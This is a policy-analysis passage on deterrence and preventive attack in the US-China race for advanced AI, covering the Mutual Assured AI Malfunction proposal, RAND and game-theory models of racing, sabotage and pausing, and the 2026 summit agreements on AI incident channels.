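In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that the threat of sabotage could keep any state from trying to dominate others through AI. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Instead of threatening to retaliate after an attack, as in nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to disable a rival's AI project before it succeeds, by anything from covert interference to physical damage.

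Wildeford and Delaney break the argument into steps. A country with superintelligence would dominate the others, so China would rather risk war than let the United States get it first. The United States would rather accept limits on its AI than fight a war with China. Both therefore hold back, and the balance of power survives.

Each step depends on the one before, and Wildeford and Delaney doubt most of them. AI improves gradually, so no single advance is clearly the one to attack, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. Rivals may not be able to see how far a programme has got, and destroyed data centres can be rebuilt elsewhere. Sabotage could also start the war it is supposed to prevent. American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so Chinese leaders might decide that sabotage was a greater risk than the chance of American domination.

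Mazarr adds that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks the policy would be dangerous if leaders did take it seriously, because each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia" for a sign that it was time to strike.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied to these and other critics in September 2025. They argue that most of the dangers come from the race itself and would exist even if no one had proposed deterrence. Because sabotage happens before the rival succeeds, it doesn't require weapons that can survive a first strike, and it can work even if the victim never learns who did it. They also propose a threshold that states could watch for, the point at which AI systems take over AI research entirely. They expect superintelligence to follow months or years later, which would leave time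 to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue persuasively that the prospect of sabotage can deter a state even if it couldn't prove who was responsible. Their answer to another objection is weaker. Iskander Rehman and colleagues had pointed out that a state loses its programme whether it halts the work itself or rivals destroy it, so the threat gives a determined racer little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats could still steer the racer towards less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection. That may be true, but it would achieve less than preventing a bid for dominance.

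Probability weighting strengthens the objection. Suppose the leading state already counts its AI programme as part of what it has. Halting brings a certain loss of 100. Continuing brings a 95 per cent chance of sabotage, with a loss of 110, and a 5 per cent chance of losing nothing. The state should halt if it goes by expected loss, which is 104.5 for continuing. But the felt loss is 53.2 for continuing and 57.5 for halting, so its leaders continue. The certainty effect therefore makes the leading state more willing to risk being sabotaged, just as it makes the lagging state more willing to gamble on sabotage.

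The debate leaves the psychology of leaders rather unclear. Hendrycks and Khoja write that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and take no cooperative measures, but they also dismiss objections based on whether leaders are rational, because nuclear deterrence has worked even though its assumptions were strained. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* takes the middle position that deterrence needs leaders who respond to costs and benefits, but not perfectly rational ones. It adds that anyone applying deterrence to China should pay more attention to Chinese perceptions and tolerance of risk. Wildeford and Delaney mention one bias that favours peace. People regard training an AI as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous, and leaders may stick to that view even when the theory implies they should attack.

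### When RAND's researchers expect an attack

The most systematic study of preventive attack over AI is by Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper from 2025. They asked what would tempt a state to use force, either to stop a rival from getting AGI or to keep AGI for itself. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables they use:

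- what kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect
- how well the available forms of attack would work
- what those attacks would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway.

An attack is most likely when leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages from AI, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state to keep its lead. They must also believe that force would work, with losses they could accept. These conditions are close to Levy's conditions for preventive war.

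*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* examines three scenarios. According to its abstract, the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The leading state may therefore pose the greatest risk of attack.

That fits Levy's theory better than it may seem, because a state that alone has AGI can win now but expects that to change. Its leaders would have new capabilities to use and a date by which the rival might catch up. A lagging state has strong reason to fear the future but may have no attack that would work.

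Probability weighting has the opposite effect, since it makes a state that will probably win more cautious and one that will probably lose bolder. Extending this to AGI is an inference, not a finding of the study. The effect could narrow the difference between the two cases, but there is no evidence that it would reverse their order.

Burdette and Demelash explain attacks by what leaders believe and whether force looks worthwhile to them. The leaders they describe calculate, though possibly from mistaken beliefs, and none of the four variables requires them to give certainty extra weight. In the study's grimmest passage, leaders expect to end up "at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction" and think they can prevent it without a general war. Leaders who believed that could decide to attack based on ordinary expected utility.

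There is some evidence that beliefs of this kind affect what people recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises about how the US government should respond to the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought AGI gave an advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, one that would bypass the government's usual procedures. But an exercise can't separate the effect of thinking a loss is certain from the effect of thinking it is large or close.

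### Racing because defeat seems guaranteed

Some writers predict that states will race to AGI even if they think it may destroy everyone. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says they will do so because the alternative is "guaranteed defeat and the loss of sovereignty". That sounds like the certainty effect, but the economic model behind this kind of claim can predict a race without it.

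*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) starts from the usual theory of investment, in which uncertainty is a reason to wait, and models two states deciding when to deploy AGI. The winner gets nearly everything and the loser almost nothing, but a catastrophe would hurt both equally no matter who caused it. That harm therefore cancels out when a state compares going first with waiting, so making the catastrophe worse doesn't slow the race. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which states deploy even though the expected result is negative. The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because the expected result of deploying falls while the pressure to go first stays the same.

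A simplified version uses two rows of the table. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AGI causes a loss of 2,000 for everyone, whoever builds it. Accepting the rival's lead then has an expected loss of 0.1 × 2,000 + 0.9 × 100 = 290, and racing has an expected loss of 0.1 × 2,000 + 0.9 × 90 = 281. Racing is still better, and raising the 2,000 to 20,000 wouldn't change that.

But this conclusion holds only if the chance of catastrophe is the same whether or not the state races. If racing raises it from 10 to 11 per cent, because both sides cut corners, the expected loss from racing rises to about 300 and the state should stay out. Tan himself argues that competition erodes safety, so the choice depends heavily on how much one more racer adds to the danger. The conclusion also assumes that the loser gets almost nothing, which Fearon disputes in his chapter.

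Tan writes that nations will rationally choose a slim chance of survival over "certain doom". "Rationally" is accurate, because Tan's earlier draft, *The Suicide Region* (2025), specifies two risk-neutral states, which judge options by their average result and give certainty no extra weight. A risk-neutral state that gets nothing by waiting will take any gamble worth more than nothing on average. Leaders who overweight a slim chance would also race in some conditions where a risk-neutral state would wait, but a race to AGI would not be evidence that leaders had overweighted their chances.

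Other models of rational states give less gloomy answers. Tan discusses one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of going first. He attributes the difference to timing, because their states choose before the race begins, while his are already racing. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but if they play only once, each chooses to sabotage the other. Repeated play and the possibility of a first strike make matters worse, but adding the accumulated risks of misuse and loss of control can create conditions for cooperation. Assuming that leaders are rational therefore doesn't settle whether they will race, sabotage or hold back.

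### What distorted weights could add

If leaders weigh probabilities as people in experiments do, believing that a loss is certain and permanent should make every gamble more attractive. In the table, when decline is certain, racing has a felt loss 13 points lower than acceptance. Suppose the leaders instead put the chance of decline at 60 per cent. Racing still brings a loss of 10 points and has a 20 per cent chance of preventing decline, so its expected loss is 58, slightly lower than the 60 for acceptance. But its felt loss is 31.9, compared with 29.8 for acceptance, so the leaders stay out of the race.

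Sabotage loses its appeal in a similar way. Suppose sabotage loses the state 10 points whatever happens, and success reduces the loss from decline to 20 points. For leaders who ignore the nuclear risk, the advantage of sabotage over acceptance then falls from 18 points to 2 when the chance of decline drops to 60 per cent. An official who says that whoever gets AGI first will rule for ever may only want a research budget approved, but the same claim can also be used to justify much riskier policies.

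The treatment of a small nuclear risk also matters most for sabotage. In the table, a 0.5 per cent chance of nuclear war makes sabotage slightly worse than negotiating or copying by expected loss. Sabotage is the first choice of leaders who ignore that chance, but it ranks below racing, copying and negotiating for those who overweight it. This holds under all the other parameters used earlier, so the prediction depends much more on whether leaders consider the risk at all than on the exact formula.

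The risk of a nuclear crisis could easily be missing from the decision. A planner may describe a covert operation as the safe alternative to war, and it is safer than war. Intelligence agencies already spy on and interfere with rivals, nearly always without a nuclear crisis, and people who learn from experience tend to neglect rare events. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend escalating in steps, each meant to warn the rival and leave time for talks, but a cabinet that approves the steps one at a time may never consider their total risk.

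Leaders who can picture a nuclear war would be more careful about risking one. Photographs and survivors' accounts from Hiroshima show what a nuclear weapon does to a city, but nobody has seen a country defeated by AGI. Dread of nuclear war should therefore make leaders more willing to live with a rival's lead than to launch an attack that might escalate. It would have much less effect on leaders who expect the rival to use AGI to destroy them. Nuclear war may also not remain easier to picture than defeat by AGI, because one spectacular AI-assisted attack, even a limited one, would show leaders what such a defeat could look like.

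## What would make a state behind in AI less willing to gamble

A lagging state has less reason to attack if it loses less by staying at peace, if an attack would probably fail or bring heavy punishment, or if its leaders take the risk of nuclear war into account. Researchers have proposed measures to create each of these conditions, mostly as advice to the United States. Nobody has tested these measures on governments, and the predictions from decision weights are again inferences.

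### Making the loss smaller or less certain

If leaders are certain they will lose 100 points because of a rival's lead, a credible 5 per cent chance of avoiding that loss lowers the felt loss of accepting the lead from 57.5 to 48.9. If they instead think the chance of the loss is 60 per cent, cutting it to 55 per cent lowers the felt loss only from 29.8 to 27.9. Expected loss falls by 5 points in both cases, but felt loss falls over four times as much in the first because the decision weight drops fastest just below certainty.

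The leading state could offer compensation instead, such as guaranteed access to its AI services. To match the effect of that 5 per cent chance, the compensation would have to reduce the certain loss from 100 to about 83. Under these parameters, offering the chance is a much smaller concession than offering compensation. But some leaders will treat a 5 per cent chance as no chance, so 10 per cent is a safer target, and it favoured peace under every set of parameters tried earlier.

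An assurance has no effect if leaders are sure it will be broken, because the calculation uses their own estimate of the odds. Suppose the leading state promises not to use AGI to coerce its rival, and keeping the promise would spare the rival the whole loss. If the rival's leaders are sure the promise will be broken, they feel the full loss. If they see a one-in-ten chance that it will be kept, the felt loss falls to 44.6, so even a promise they strongly distrust can make peace more bearable.

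A promise of this kind may also influence leaders under the pseudo-certainty effect, who think only about what happens once the rival has AGI.

Mazarr proposes a strategy of restraint and assurance instead of threats of attack. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would write this promise into its doctrine and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it wants to subjugate others. The two countries could also cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Mazarr also recommends better intelligence on AI progress, continued investment and, most importantly, resilience, which includes dispersing AI facilities and preparing society to work through disruption. He argues that deterrence by threatened sabotage reverses the logic of the Cold War, when nuclear peace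 came from each side's ability to retaliate after an attack.

A promise not to attack would help a lagging state that still hopes to catch up, because it makes racing safer. It would help less if the state is sure it has already lost and fears what the winner will do next. Mazarr's call for continued American investment could make that state more certain of its loss. He concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

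Karl Mueller's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues suggests other forms of reassurance, including technology exchange between American and Chinese companies and deliberately leaving American AI facilities vulnerable so that China could punish a broken promise. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign governments will believe actions over words. He thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well.

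Assurances are failing if the lagging state's officials still write in their own planning papers that the rival will inevitably dominate their country. If their government hurries to build substitutes for everything the rival has offered to share, benefit-sharing is failing.

The usual objection is that nobody can enforce such promises. In Fearon's model of preventive war, the rising state cannot bind itself, and AI makes promises hard to verify as well. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military AI are almost impossible to tell apart. Inspectors would need to see algorithms, training data and patterns of use, which could expose military weaknesses and industrial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military systems to carry watermarks or use distinct hardware. Companies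 might join to keep lucrative government customers. A cartel could make military AI easier to recognise, but a state with a decisive lead could still leave.

The lagging state can reduce its loss without trusting anyone. In Fearon's view of nuclear deterrence, the most important step is to keep nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike. He also guesses that AGI will favour defenders in conventional war, because attackers have to cross ground and expose themselves. Jackson makes an economic case for resilience, arguing that if AI accidents become normal, even a modest advantage in coping with them could compound into a decisive one. Putting nuclear forces on higher alert after a rival's AI announcement would be a worrying sign that, despite the state's resilience, its leaders still believe one breakthrough abroad would disarm them.

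Mueller also advises the leading state not to oversell AGI's military potential when its rival is insecure, although he admits that companies seeking investment are heard more than the government. A government that follows this advice could mislead its rival if it plays AI down. If AGI then proved decisive, a lagging state that had believed the reassurance would have prepared too little and would have no reason to believe the next one. Governments can avoid this by publishing what they know along with their doubts, which would also make the lagging state's loss look less certain.

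### When a pause serves self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when two selfish states would stop developing superintelligence. Each state either races or pauses. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when *W* is 1. A winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, in which case both states lose *C*.

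If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/\sigma}}$$

where Δ is the size of its lead and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When the leader pauses, the lagging state will pause too if

$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\left(1 - e^{-(1-s)/\sigma}\right)P - 1$$

where *s* is 0.85, the chance that a winner that raced keeps control. A similar formula gives the cost at which the leader pauses even if its rival races. With a lead of 0.2, the two formulas give these thresholds:

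| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Uncertainty (σ) | Leader pauses even if its rival races | Lagging state joins a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | *C* above 1.4 | *C* above 3.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | *C* above 0.6 | *C* above 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | *C* above 0.7 | *C* above 1.6 |

In the first row, both states race if the harm from losing control is less than 1.4 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.4 and 3.6 times, the leader pauses and the lagging state races, hoping to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion. Above 3.6 times, both pause.

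The lagging state is therefore harder to persuade. Its threshold falls when the winner's advantage is smaller, because it has less to gain by winning. The threshold also falls when uncertainty is greater, because skipping safety work improves the state's odds less. These states give every probability its true weight, so the case for sharing benefits doesn't depend on the certainty effect, though distorted weights would strengthen that case.

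When the two states are evenly matched, there is a range of costs at which each would pause if it could count on the other to pause. Diplomacy matters most in that range. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a research summary from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, accepts that problems of trust and verification could still prevent a pause. A pause would be failing if either state's chips and electricity were going to sites that outsiders could not inspect.

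A pause can be rational in the model, but there is little evidence that governments are approaching the point where it would be. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, new safety institutes and polls of Americans to argue that people increasingly fear losing control of AI. Those polls are weak evidence of how leaders in Washington or Beijing compare a loss of control with defeat by a rival. Two of the seven researchers also work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. In the model, each state chooses only once, and both agree on how bad losing control would be.

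### Making an attack less likely to pay

The three parts of Mueller's scheme for averting attacks on AI programmes correspond to denial, punishment and inducement in deterrence theory. Inducement covers the rewards and assurances already described. Denial uses active defences, concealment, hardened facilities and spare capacity to make an attack less likely to succeed. Punishment threatens the attacker with retaliation.

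Denial has to go a long way if the lagging state sees no alternative. In the earlier table of options, successful sabotage left the state with a loss of 30 and failed sabotage left it with a loss of 110. For leaders who ignore the nuclear risk, reducing the chance of success has this effect:

| Chance that sabotage succeeds | Felt loss from sabotage |
|---|---|
| 50% | 39.3 |
| 25% | 46.7 |
| 10% | 53.0 |
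| 5% | 56.2 |

Defences against sabotage protect the leading state far better when the state behind has another option, such as negotiating. If its only alternative is to accept the other's lead, which has a felt loss of 57.5, its leaders will still prefer sabotage at a 5 per cent chance of success and will switch only when that chance falls to about 3 per cent. If they compared expected losses, they would switch at 12.5 per cent. Negotiating has a felt loss of 42.2, so leaders who think talks are possible will prefer them once the chance of successful sabotage falls below about 40 per cent.

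Mueller reaches a related conclusion without using decision weights. He points out that denial works only if attacking is expensive, because a state loses little by trying a cheap attack that will probably fail. Some attacks on AI, such as hacking, cost very little. The defender also has to pay for defences in advance, and an attacker can look for whichever weakness remains.

Threatening retaliation avoids some of that expense. If retaliation added a certain loss of 20 whether or not the sabotage succeeded, the felt loss from sabotage would rise from 39.3 to 50.0, about as much as if defences had cut the chance of success from 50 to 16 per cent. But it is hard to make retaliation certain. An attacker that expects to stay hidden has little to fear, and a precise red line lets an attacker safely do anything just short of it. Retaliating only against the attacker's own AI programme may not deter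 it either, since a state that is losing the race might willingly give up its weaker programme to destroy the stronger one.

Mueller expects nuclear threats to be more effective because leaders take even a small chance of catastrophe seriously. The experiments on rare events suggest he is too optimistic about some experienced leaders.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) builds a wider plan for the United States around denial. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI-enabled weapons. The strategy's priority is to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AI takes, and to keep as many options open as possible afterwards. It does not aim to win the race or slow it down. Frelinger and Mueller write for the leading state, but a lagging state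 could borrow the idea. If it expected to ride out a rival's arrival at AGI, it would have less to lose by staying at peace.

Because of the certainty effect, protecting the leader's programme could make the lagging state more willing to gamble. If the lagging state had counted on being able to disrupt that programme as a last resort, strong defences would make its decline look more certain and remove one of its alternatives to war. Protection is therefore safer when the leading state also offers its rival some way to avoid the decline.

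Other measures also conflict with each other. Mueller notes that a state cannot be both well protected and vulnerable enough to reassure its rival, and that sharing technology reduces suspicion but improves the rival's ability to attack. Striking the rival's capabilities first, which he includes as an extension of denial, could confirm the rival's worst fears. He thinks spare capacity and better methods of tracing attacks create fewer conflicts, since neither threatens anyone.

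Denial is failing if the state's own experts, playing the attacker, keep finding cheap attacks that would work. Punishment is failing if small attacks continue and either nobody can identify who is responsible or the state can but does nothing.

### Keeping the nuclear risk in view

A small chance of nuclear war can deter leaders from sabotage only if they take it into account. The simplest way to make them do so is to put a number on it, so an options paper should estimate even a small chance, with a range to show the uncertainty. It should also give the total risk of the plan, so that leaders see it before they approve the first step.

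In survey experiments published in 2017, Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser found that national security professionals were less willing to support risky actions, and more interested in gathering further information, when they received probabilities as numbers. But when the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made overconfidence worse, especially among the least accurate. This suggests that people with a record of accuracy should make the estimates.

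Berejikian and Zwald ran experiments in which members of the public considered military options in crises over the defence of an ally. Changing only the wording of the possible outcomes changed how much risk people accepted and how willing they were to escalate. Reframing can therefore change a judgement about security, but that doesn't mean it improves the judgement, since neither description was the correct one. An adviser could still use the finding as a check by describing each option twice, once by what the state would lose and once by what it would keep. If the minister's preference reverses, it probably depends on the wording.

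Drawing attention to nuclear danger can make a state easier to coerce. Its leaders may overweight a small risk, and talking publicly about their fear of escalation may invite threats. The government can reduce this problem by keeping its estimates private and by showing ministers the expected loss next to the probability, so that they neither ignore the risk nor exaggerate it.

These methods are failing if officials describe escalation as "unlikely" in options papers without giving a number, or if they estimate the risk of each new step separately and never combine the estimates. If the state makes concessions every time a rival puts its forces on alert, that would suggest the methods have made it too cautious.

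### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have made visible progress on only one measure, crisis channels. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold talks on AI's risks and benefits in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The summit ended without a binding agreement on AI (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026).

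On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US-China AI talks should help to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither side had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

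Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

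An incident channel could prevent a dangerous mistake. If a fault ruined a Chinese training run, leaders in Beijing might suspect American sabotage, and a channel would let them ask Washington before they responded. It would help only if they believed the answer. The channel is failing if neither side sends a message after a serious incident, or if an alert gets no reply. Keeping humans involved in military decisions should make it harder for a machine to start a war by itself, but they may still neglect a small risk of nuclear escalation.

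Reports of the meetings mention no promise by either country to leave the other's AI programme alone, no limits on how either may use a lead and no plan to share the benefits. So although the talks may reduce the risk of escalation, they do little to change what a lagging state expects to lose. The new American chip rule, which took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, probably makes that loss look more certain to Beijing. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could at least settle which incidents require an alert and who must answer it.
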